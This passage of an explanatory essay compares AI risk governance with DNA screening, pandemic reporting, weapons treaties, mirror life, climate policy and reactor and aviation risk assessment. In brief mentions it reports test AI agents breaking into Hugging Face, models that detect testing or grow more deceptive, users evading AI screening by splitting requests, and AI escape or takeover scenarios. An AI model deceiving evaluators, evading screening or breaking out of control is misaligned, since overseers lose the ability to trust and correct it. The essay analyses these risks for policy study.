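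The limit can't fall much further without causing false alarms. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of 50 has 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences. A match with a pathogen at that length is very unlikely to be a coincidence, although a harmless relative of the pathogen may share the same stretch. A stretch of ten letters has only about a million possible sequences, so harmless orders would routinely match by chance.

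In November 2026 the US government made screening of synthetic DNA compulsory for the research it funds. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on an article in *Science*, reports that scientists with federal money will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. The biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomes them but warns that an attacker could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, points out that the rules don't cover machines already in use.

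NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend screening to other customers. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that requirements for access to the American market could also spread screening abroad without a treaty.

AI companies already screen users' requests in much the same way, and users can similarly evade the screening by splitting a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. Better records and cooperation between companies would help prevent both kinds of evasion. So AI developers can adopt and improve screening to guard against misuse.

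DNA screening assumes that suppliers can recognise a dangerous order by reading it, and AI has begun to weaken that assumption. In a study published in October 2025, screening software missed some AI-redesigned protein sequences in computer tests. Screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, describes a US standard under which suppliers should flag sequences for what they do, even if they don't resemble any on a list. The promised guidance on how to do this was still missing eleven days before the standard was due to take effect.

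Nobody has a list of dangerous patterns to look for in a model's weights. A regulator who had the weights couldn't search them for a sequence of numbers that meant "can design a weapon", and would have to run the model and test it. Research into how models work internally might eventually make the weights readable enough for such a search.

### Noticing an outbreak and reporting it

When prevention fails, early warning helps a great deal. If cases double every three days, an outbreak grows tenfold in ten days, so a country that notices it ten days sooner has a tenth as many patients to trace.

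The International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in their modern form in 2005, set deadlines for assessing and reporting health threats. A government has 48 hours to assess whether a worrying event has serious effects, is unusual, could spread to other countries, or might lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these apply, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.

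Disease surveillance works because sick people go to doctors, and many doctors in different places can notice that something is wrong. It works badly when a disease causes no symptoms for years, as with HIV, which spread for decades before doctors identified AIDS in 1981. With AI, the earliest signs of trouble will often be in the developer's own logs, which outsiders can't see, and the company may prefer not to disclose them.

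Governments have also kept quiet about outbreaks. China was slow to disclose SARS in 2003, and in response the 2005 International Health Regulations let WHO act on unofficial reports. AI regulators could similarly protect whistleblowers and collect reports from the owners of networks that AI systems attack. The problem of concealment differs only in degree between AI and pandemics, unless an AI system can hide its activity from everyone who might report it.

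Countries also need a reason to report. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. Similarly, regulators could halt the work of an AI developer that reports a loss of control, while a less honest rival carries on.

The dispute over what countries should get in return for reporting pathogens has held up the WHO Pandemic Agreement. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the binding agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. But countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex under which they would quickly share pathogen samples and genetic sequences, and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

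Richer countries want scientists to have anonymous access to the sequences. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains the objection that poorer countries would then have no guarantee of getting vaccines made from their own data. Delegates missed a deadline in May 2026. In September they still didn't even have an agreed definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

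Arguments about who shares what remain unsettled even after a pandemic that killed millions of people, and an AI agreement would have to settle similar ones.

### Bodies, immunity and the number of targets

Sceptics of the comparison with biology think the differences matter much more than the similarities. They point out that pathogens attack bodies, which change slowly and have evolved defences over millions of years. AI could do harm through computers, power grids, financial markets, courts or elections, and nobody has tested most of these against an AI attack.

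Vaccination shows why this matters. Suppose each infected person would pass a disease to *R* others if nobody were immune. An outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds

1 − 1/*R*.

The herd immunity threshold is 67 per cent for a disease with an *R* of 3 and 93 per cent for measles, which has an *R* of about 15. Once that share of people is immune, the rest benefit too, because the virus reaches too few people it can infect to keep spreading widely.

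The herd immunity formula assumes that the virus meets people more or less at random. An AI system attacking computers could choose its targets, skipping the 67 per cent with up-to-date software and breaking into the others. Updating more machines would still protect those machines, and engineers could place weak ones behind strong ones. But the protected machines would not shield the rest just by being numerous, so defenders would have to protect nearly every machine to make up for the lack of herd immunity.

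The sceptics exaggerate how limited a pathogen's targets are, since diseases also attack crops and livestock. They also leave out two ways in which AI is easier to fight. Companies can distribute a software fix within hours, whereas regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. And a virus gets everything it needs to multiply from its host, while a frontier model needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which people can switch off if they know where the model is running.

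The sceptics also argue that biology has money and rules behind it. The world spends around $10 trillion a year on health, and hospitals and laboratories know what to report and to whom. AI oversight has had little money and few rules, but governments can supply both. California and the European Union already require some AI companies to report serious incidents.

A careless microbiologist may well be the first to fall ill, so laboratory rules protect the people who have to follow them. AI engineers have no such immediate reason to be careful. Liability and the threat of prosecution could give them one, though probably a weaker one than the fear of a deadly infection.

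### A treaty without inspectors

International law gives biology another, limited advantage over AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and AI has no equivalent. But the convention set up no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, expanded its own weapons programme in the same decade. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

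An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people in 1979, and Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten bad meat. But investigators later plotted the victims' movements and found that the locations lay in a line downwind of a military plant, according to the Hindustan Times article on biosecurity. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the country had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Other states spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial secrets.

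A ban on dangerous AI that relied on trust would be open to the same abuse. But AI would be easier to inspect in one respect, because a biological weapons programme can hide in an ordinary vaccine factory, while training a frontier model currently takes a data centre so large that outsiders can see the building and its power supply. An AI system's escape might also leave evidence that the state responsible couldn't destroy, such as records on the foreign networks the system attacked. At Sverdlovsk, however, outsiders took more than a decade to establish what had happened.

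### Deciding not to build something

Biologists have also paused work before anyone was hurt. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and in July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

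One precaution was to use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so containment depended less on doors and filters. An AI developer could try something similar by building a model that runs only on chips holding a secret key, so that a stolen or escaped copy would be useless.

The pause on research lasted only about seven months. In 1976 NIH turned the Asilomar proposals into guidelines, which funders could enforce because much of the research depended on public money. NIH later relaxed the guidelines as experience suggested that the risk was lower than feared. Its *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards. AI researchers held their own conference at Asilomar in 2017 and published a set of principles. When an open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models,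 no leading company stopped.

Mirror life is a more demanding precedent, because its opponents want nobody ever to build it. Many biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of these molecules, and biologists might one day assemble a whole bacterium from them. Immune systems often recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

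In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report on the risks. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had made creating these organisms a long-term research goal but changed their minds after analysing the danger. The group estimated that the technology was at least a decade away.

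The danger is uncertain because nobody has ever seen a mirror organism. It would find fewer usable nutrients than ordinary organisms do. British scientific advisers have noted that its structure might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to the news site kz24.news.

The warning has nevertheless had some effect. The 2026 US policy on dangerous research bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. No government has banned their creation outright, and scientists disagree about whether to do so yet. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, describes near-agreement that mirror life should not be created but finds that preventing it is harder than it looks.

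Mirror life has several features that people sometimes treat as unique to AI. It could reproduce, its release might be irreversible, and scientists opposed it before any accident. So none of these features is enough to make AI risk different in kind. The table shows why biologists have found restraint easier than AI developers have.

| | Combining DNA in 1974 | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
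| How close was it? | Experiments had just begun | At least ten years away | Already in use |
| Who could build it? | A limited number of laboratories, many with public funding | Nobody yet | A few companies, with others following |
| What would they give up? | Some months of research | Little, since mirror molecules would stay legal | Large profits and perhaps military advantage |
| Where is the line? | Named types of experiment | A mirror cell that can reproduce | No agreed limit |
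| What did experts think? | Most accepted caution | Most oppose building it | They are deeply divided |

Commercial stakes seem to matter most to whether a technology can be renounced. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that mirror bacteria are easier to renounce than nuclear weapons were because nobody has made them and they appear to lack substantial benefits. Drug companies are interested in mirror molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, but they don't need a living mirror cell to make them.

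People have sometimes given up larger benefits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, manufacturers could have sought to test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have made vaccines available sooner and saved many lives. None of them won approval for the first vaccines that way. Medical ethics and regulators' caution were strong reasons against such trials. Most of the benefit would also have gone to the public rather than the manufacturer, whereas an AI company that holds back a better model gives up its own revenue.

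Restraint can also fail because of one person. Most scientists opposed editing the genes of human embryos that would become children, but He Jiankui, a researcher in China, did it anyway and announced the first births in 2018. A Chinese court sent him to prison. Punishing him afterwards was possible because the harm didn't spread, but harm from a mirror bacterium or a superintelligence might spread.

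*A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, includes the argument that legitimate laboratories should stop well short of creating mirror life, because terrorists couldn't create it unless respectable scientists had already solved most of the problems. This would mean giving up some useful research. Frontier AI developers may also be making it easier for less careful developers to follow them, since the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. A firebreak in AI would have to stop research on efficient training methods as well as large models, and research on training methods is much harder to detect than a data centre.

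*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), advises the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects another country of pursuing it. This makes sense because having its own mirror bacteria would not protect the country from someone else's. The same advice would apply to an AI system that its makers couldn't control, since it would not protect them from a rival's either. But governments that expect to stay in control of their AI don't have this reason to give it up.

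## Comparison with climate change

Governments have also found it hard to give up fossil fuels, even though they know far more about the harm from burning them than about the dangers of AI. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide in the air increased. Charles David Keeling began measuring the gas in the air above Hawaii in 1958, and governments signed their first climate treaty in 1992. Governments therefore had decades of warning about a problem whose cause could be measured and whose link to that cause was known.

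### Degrees per tonne

According to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021), part of the Sixth Assessment Report by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO₂ that people have emitted. The best estimate is 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes:

warming ≈ 0.45 °C × (billions of tonnes of CO₂ ÷ 1,000).

People emitted about 2,400 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, for which the formula gives 1.08 °C, close to the warming they had caused by then. At roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, they add about 0.018 °C a year, or 0.18 °C a decade. A government that wants to limit further warming to half a degree can work out how much CO₂ the world may still emit:

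0.5 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 1,100 billion tonnes.

That is about 28 years of emissions at the current rate. The likely range is 20 to 46 years, because the IPCC's likely range for the warming caused by 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂ is 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Anywhere in that range, halving emissions doubles the time, and warming from CO₂ stops only when net emissions fall to about zero. Scientists know much less about how badly each extra degree will hurt farmers or coastal cities.

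Nobody has found a comparable quantity for AI. Regulators can measure the computation that goes into a model, but the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. They can also look at test scores, but a test can't measure further progress once models get nearly everything right. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent.

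These scores also measure ability, which is only part of the danger. A model that can write attack software may be fairly safe on an isolated computer and very dangerous with internet access and an administrator's password. The panel therefore wants evaluators to test the whole system in use, including its tools, surroundings and users.

A tonne of CO₂ emitted in Denmark warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in the United States, because the gas mixes through the atmosphere. The effects of AI seem to depend much more on where people use it. The panel cites a study in which employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, and a Danish study that found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The two studies covered different groups of workers, so comparing them may exaggerate the contrast, but the panel takes them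 as evidence that institutions change the outcome.

A carbon budget works because one quantity, the world's total carbon dioxide emissions, largely determines the warming. No single quantity determines the harm from AI in this way, and better measurement probably wouldn't change that, because the harm depends so heavily on what people connect a model to and how well they defend themselves. So AI does seem to differ in kind from climate change in that it can't be managed with a worldwide budget. Regulators could still count specific harms, such as AI-enabled frauds or break-ins by AI agents, just as health agencies count measles cases and hospital infections separately without having a single number for the danger of disease.

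### Keeping the science up to date

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its authors wrote three drafts of the 2021 volume on physical science and received more than 70,000 comments, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* (2021). Government delegates, who must approve the summary, then spent two weeks agreeing on it line by line. The procedure is slow, but a government that has approved every line can't easily dismiss the findings later.

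AI has two main counterparts to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The UK government led 28 countries and the European Union in launching the first, which became the International AI Safety Report. The UN General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment cited climate change as a reason to think a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action.

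| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Volunteer scientists; member governments | More than 100 experts; advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies | 40 experts serving three-year terms |
| Time between main reports | Eight years between the last two volumes on physical science | About a year between the first two editions, with an update in between | About a year |
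| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, line by line for the summary | No | No |
| Status | Working on its seventh assessment | Second edition published in February 2026 | Preliminary report published in July 2026; next annual report due for a UN meeting in May 2027 |

AI can change a lot in a year. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows between 3.3-fold and eightfold between annual reports. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the team behind the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, had argued that one report a year was too few.

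The UN panel soon faced this problem. It published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and later that month AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The panel responded on 21 September with a brief on the incident, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Ten weeks is very fast by the IPCC's standards, so the need for speed looks like a difference in degree from climate change. The panel could move that fast partly because its findings don't need the UN's approval, but for the same reason no government has committed itself to them.

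The two AI bodies are less independent than they look, since Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be. But other panel members have different instincts. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes one of them, the Google DeepMind executive Joëlle Barral, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful".

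A more serious weakness is that both bodies depend on companies for much of their evidence. Any university can put a sensor on a mountain and check Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements. The panel notes that government experts on AI mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. Governments could fix this by requiring access, but they would then face a problem that Keeling never had, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

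### Promises that nobody can add up

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own climate target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. Experts review the reports, but a country that misses its target faces no penalty. This arrangement is called pledge and review.

Climate vigilance works as well as it does because countries count emissions in a common unit. Suppose three countries emit 10, 6 and 4 billion tonnes a year and promise cuts of 50, 20 and 10 per cent. Their emissions would fall to 5, 4.8 and 3.6 billion tonnes, or 13.4 billion in total. If the goal is 11 billion, the promises fall 2.4 billion tonnes short.

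AI companies have made voluntary promises too. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen of them promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The UN panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own thresholds, but without standardised tests or outside verification. One company's threshold may concern help for amateur weapon-makers and another's the automation of AI research, so nobody can add up the promises to calculate what is missing.

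Common definitions and outside checks would help with that. A deeper problem is that every developer has to comply if any one of them could cause the danger alone. Nine careful AI companies may not be able to protect anyone from a tenth that loses control of a very dangerous model. Pledge and review tolerates some failures on climate because the harm from emissions adds up gradually, so a country's cuts still do some good if its neighbour breaks its promise.

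### Knowing and not acting

Climate policy may seem a poor model for AI, because governments have known about climate change for decades without solving it. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and annual CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 per cent. When the UN panel on AI released its preliminary report, its co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, said that the world "can no longer say we did not know", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The record on climate suggests that knowing about a risk does not ensure that governments act on it.

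The political response to the panel has so far been modest. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that in September 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted the call for governments to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

Climate diplomacy has produced national emissions inventories, common accounting rules and regular expert review, so governments can see how far they have come and how far they are falling short. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century, down from 3–3.5 °C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement, partly because solar panels have become cheaper. For AI, UN News (2026) reports that more than 40 governance frameworks and guidelines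 exist, but that people rarely test whether they work.

Some people think political will is the main obstacle in both fields. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who thinks that about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would probably remove much of the risk from misaligned AI. If he is right, AI safety mostly needs more effort. But the UN panel finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. Engineers already know that wind turbines and solar panels can replace coal power stations. With enough political will, governments could fund the search for an equivalent in AI, but researchers might not find one.

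### Few producers and a good substitute

The Montreal Protocol is a major success of environmental diplomacy. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the treaty two years later. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls.

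Phasing out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol was easier because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's supply and could develop replacements. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and outsiders could detect cheating. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down.

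Frontier AI also has few producers. The UN panel counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. At several steps in the supply chain, such as making the machines that print the most advanced chips, one company has at least 80 per cent of the world market. A treaty could therefore begin with a short list of companies, although the list will probably grow as building these models takes less computation.

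Finding substitutes is a bigger problem. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which gas kept it cold, but customers of AI companies often want the same broad abilities that make a model dangerous. Narrow systems can replace some general ones. AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and it can't plan a cyberattack. But no narrow system can replace an agent that writes software, searches the web and runs a project. Developers would have to find a safer way to provide those abilities, or governments would have to persuade people to do without them.

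### Sudden and gradual AI catastrophes

How well climate policy serves as a model also depends on the kind of AI catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

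Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, while criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Surveillance grows and trust in institutions falls. None of these problems would destroy civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to handle. She chose the problems to illustrate her hypothesis, so the scenario doesn't show how likely such a collapse is.

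A slow decline in resilience could leave a society unable to survive a crisis, even if nothing dramatic happens beforehand. To use invented figures, suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience and could survive a crisis that removed 50. Each year AI-driven disruptions remove 8 units and repairs restore 5. After 20 years only 40 units are left, and the same crisis would destroy the society. Cutting the yearly damage from 8 units to 5 would stop the decline, much as reaching net zero stops warming from CO₂.

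Kasirzadeh compares this kind of risk with greenhouse gases, which do little harm per tonne but a great deal in total. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because there is no common unit for propaganda, fraud and lost jobs, and she does not say where the critical thresholds lie.

Governments could nevertheless borrow a lot from climate monitoring. The UN panel says that evidence about AI's effects on society consists of "snapshots" and doesn't show how those effects build up over time. Statistical offices could ask people the same questions about trust, fraud and work every year, as Keeling's successors still measure carbon dioxide in the air. For dangers that build up gradually, monitoring AI seems to differ from monitoring the climate only in degree.

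Such records would be much less useful against a decisive catastrophe. No one could tell from thirty years of data on trust in the courts that a developer was about to lose control of a model. To guard against that, the developer needs containment and limits in place before the model runs.

### Tipping points

Climate change isn't always gradual either. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, which makes it melt faster. Beyond some level of warming, the ice would keep shrinking even if temperatures stopped rising. Estimates of that level range from about 0.8 to 3 °C, so the world may already have passed it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) notes that many changes to the oceans, ice sheets and sea level are irreversible for centuries to millennia.

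Dahlgren likens such tipping points to the moment when AI systems begin to improve themselves and progress takes off. The comparison is fair, since in both cases a self-reinforcing process could continue after people stopped driving it. This makes climate change and AI seem less different than the contrast between slow warming and a sudden takeover suggests. But Greenland's ice would take centuries or longer to melt, which would give people time to move away from the coast, while an AI system might do its damage in days.

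Governments can also leave a safety margin below a climate tipping point without knowing exactly where it is. If Greenland's threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 3 °C, limiting warming to 1.5 °C instead of 2 °C would reduce the chance of crossing it from 55 to 32 per cent. An AI developer that wanted to leave a similar margin would have no agreed scale on which to measure it.

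## Risk calculations, safety cases and layered defences

Reactor and aircraft engineers can express a safety margin as the chance of an accident per year or per flight hour. They calculate that chance by probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of small failures into the chance of a disaster. They also build in several protective layers, a practice called defence in depth. Both practices work only if engineers can list how a system might fail, estimate how often each failure happens and keep the layers from failing together.

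### From a power cut to a meltdown

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the plant has to keep cooling it for days. To work out what could happen if a storm cuts the plant off from the electricity grid, engineers draw an event tree that branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Emergency generators should start. If they don't, batteries can control a steam-driven pump for a few hours. If nobody restores the power in that time, the fuel overheats and melts.

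A fault tree runs the other way, from a failure back to its possible causes. A plant with two generators loses both if each breaks down separately, or if something they share, such as the fuel supply, goes wrong. Suppose each generator fails to start once in 20 attempts and the fuel supply fails once in 2,000. The chance of losing both is about

(0.05 × 0.05) + 0.0005 = 0.003.

If the plant loses grid power once in 20 years, and crews fail to restore it in time in one case out of five, the chance of a meltdown by this route is

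0.05 × 0.003 × 0.2 = 0.00003 per year,

or one in about 33,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. Engineers repeat the sum for burst pipes, fires, floods and anything else that could start an accident, then add the results. The sum also shows where to spend money. A third generator would cut the first term to 0.000125, and the shared fuel supply would then cause four-fifths of the failures.

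*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. The study estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 reactor-years, but reviewers concluded in 1978 that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. The study also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes were a bigger danger than the burst main pipe that regulators worried about most. In 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused about half the core to melt at Three Mile Island. The method had identified the right kind of accident, even though its estimate of the probability of a meltdown deserved little trust.

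### The targets and the record

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of industries for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives two American targets for nuclear reactors. The chance of core damage should stay below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the first figure as a benchmark for its decisions, not as a legal limit.

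The world's power reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years. Five large ones have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. That is a rate of about one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the maximum set by the American target. Counting smaller accidents at early plants, such as two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France, would raise the rate.

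At the target rate, 20,000 reactor-years should produce two cases of core damage on average, and five or more would occur by chance only about 5 per cent of the time. But that calculation assumes the three Fukushima reactors failed independently, when one tsunami disabled all of them. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives three, and three or more would occur by chance about 32 per cent of the time. The record is therefore compatible with the target, although many of the reactors in it were never required to meet this American benchmark. In the United States, one large reactor has melted down in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, compared with an average of 0.5 expected at the target rate.

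The target for aircraft is much stricter. Behrens and Özcan report that the Federal Aviation Administration aims to keep critical system failures below one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can check this by flying. Regulators arrived at the figure by starting from the historical rate of serious accidents, roughly one in a million flight hours. About a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, and an airliner has perhaps 100 systems failures that could destroy it. Each one may therefore occur at most

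10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ times per flight hour.

The target applies to each such failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. Engineers meet it mainly by duplicating systems. If two independent systems each fail once in about 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

The division by 100 makes sense only if engineers can list the dangerous failures and recognise them as dangerous. Boeing considered the possibility that the 737 MAX's flight-control software would push the nose down by mistake. But it assumed that pilots would quickly counter this, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic, which allowed the software to rely on a single sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

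### Who decides what is safe enough

Food and medicine regulators set limits too, but they rarely calculate the chance of a disaster. The table condenses what Behrens and Özcan found.

| Sector | What the regulator limits or weighs | How companies show that they comply |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Chance of core damage (United States); whether a further cut in risk would cost far more than it gained (United Kingdom) | Safety analyses and safety cases, which operators must update |
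| Food | Pesticide residues; daily intake of chemicals | Plans that name each hazard and the step in production that controls it; inspections |
| Medicines | Benefits to patients against side effects | Laboratory studies and clinical trials; monitoring after sale |
| Aviation | Chance of a catastrophic failure | Technical assessments; repeated audits |
| Frontier AI | Mostly thresholds that developers set for themselves | Mostly the developers' own tests |

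In all four older sectors, a government agency decides how much risk is acceptable, the company has to prove that it stays within the limit, and inspectors come back to check. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies mostly did all of this themselves. California and the European Union have since made parts of it compulsory, but neither has set an acceptable chance of catastrophe. Governments could set one at any time, so the missing threshold is a difference in degree, but finding out whether a company has met it is harder.

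An AI regulator might judge a model by its results without understanding how it works, as drug regulators sometimes do with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and regulators still approve drugs based on trials when nobody fully understands the mechanism. However, drug trials are good at finding common side effects and poor at finding very rare ones, which regulators look for after the drug goes on sale. Waiting until after release would be too late to find a rare AI failure that could kill millions of people.

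In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a threshold of another sort. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and it wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. It would define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

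perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next).

If a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that developers can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, though independent laboratories could if they had agreed texts and access to the models. But perplexity, like a test score, measures ability and not the chance of harm. Speed limits have the same weakness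 but still save lives, because decades of crash data show how speed relates to deaths. Nobody has similar data relating perplexity to accidents.

### Three missing inputs

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why assessors can't simply copy the reactor calculation. Someone assessing a power grid can map its generators, transformers and circuit breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine these rates according to how the parts are connected. A neural network does not divide into parts like these, though researchers have tried to find some.

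The first missing input is the failure rate. A pump manufacturer has records from thousands of similar pumps, whereas AI developers replace their models so quickly that one model's records may be of little use in predicting how often the next will fail. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's tests then showed that the newer model was more deceptive, so a good record for GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor guide to its successor. Developers could estimate failure rates better by keeping models in service for longer and pooling their incident records.

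Assessors also lack a list of ways the system might fail. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers can specify and bound failures in nuclear power and aerospace, but not in general-purpose AI. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system can even discover ways to fail that its designers never considered, and they compare assessing one to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running.

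The last input is a bounded operating range. A reactor's licence limits its power and pressure, and an airliner's manual limits its speed and altitude, so engineers only need to analyse what happens inside those limits and just beyond them. An AI agent with internet access may receive almost any request and use almost any software to carry it out.

Developers could restore this last premise by limiting their systems. A model that only reads X-rays, on a computer with no outside connection, has a narrow operating range, and a hospital can list and count the model's errors. Risk assessment needs adapting for AI of that kind, which is a difference in degree. But nobody can list all the tasks of an agent that may take on any task with any tool, so more analysis can't produce a complete list of its failures. The classical calculation does seem to fail for such an agent, which would be a difference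 in kind, unless the developer or a regulator restricts the agent. Those restrictions would remove much of what the developer's customers pay for.

### Estimates without a parts list

In Wisakanto and colleagues' own framework, assessors place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten, rather than giving exact probabilities, and write down their evidence and assumptions. To avoid assessing only widely discussed dangers, they work through four groups of features: the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace each danger forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm to the system, then record the results in a report card.

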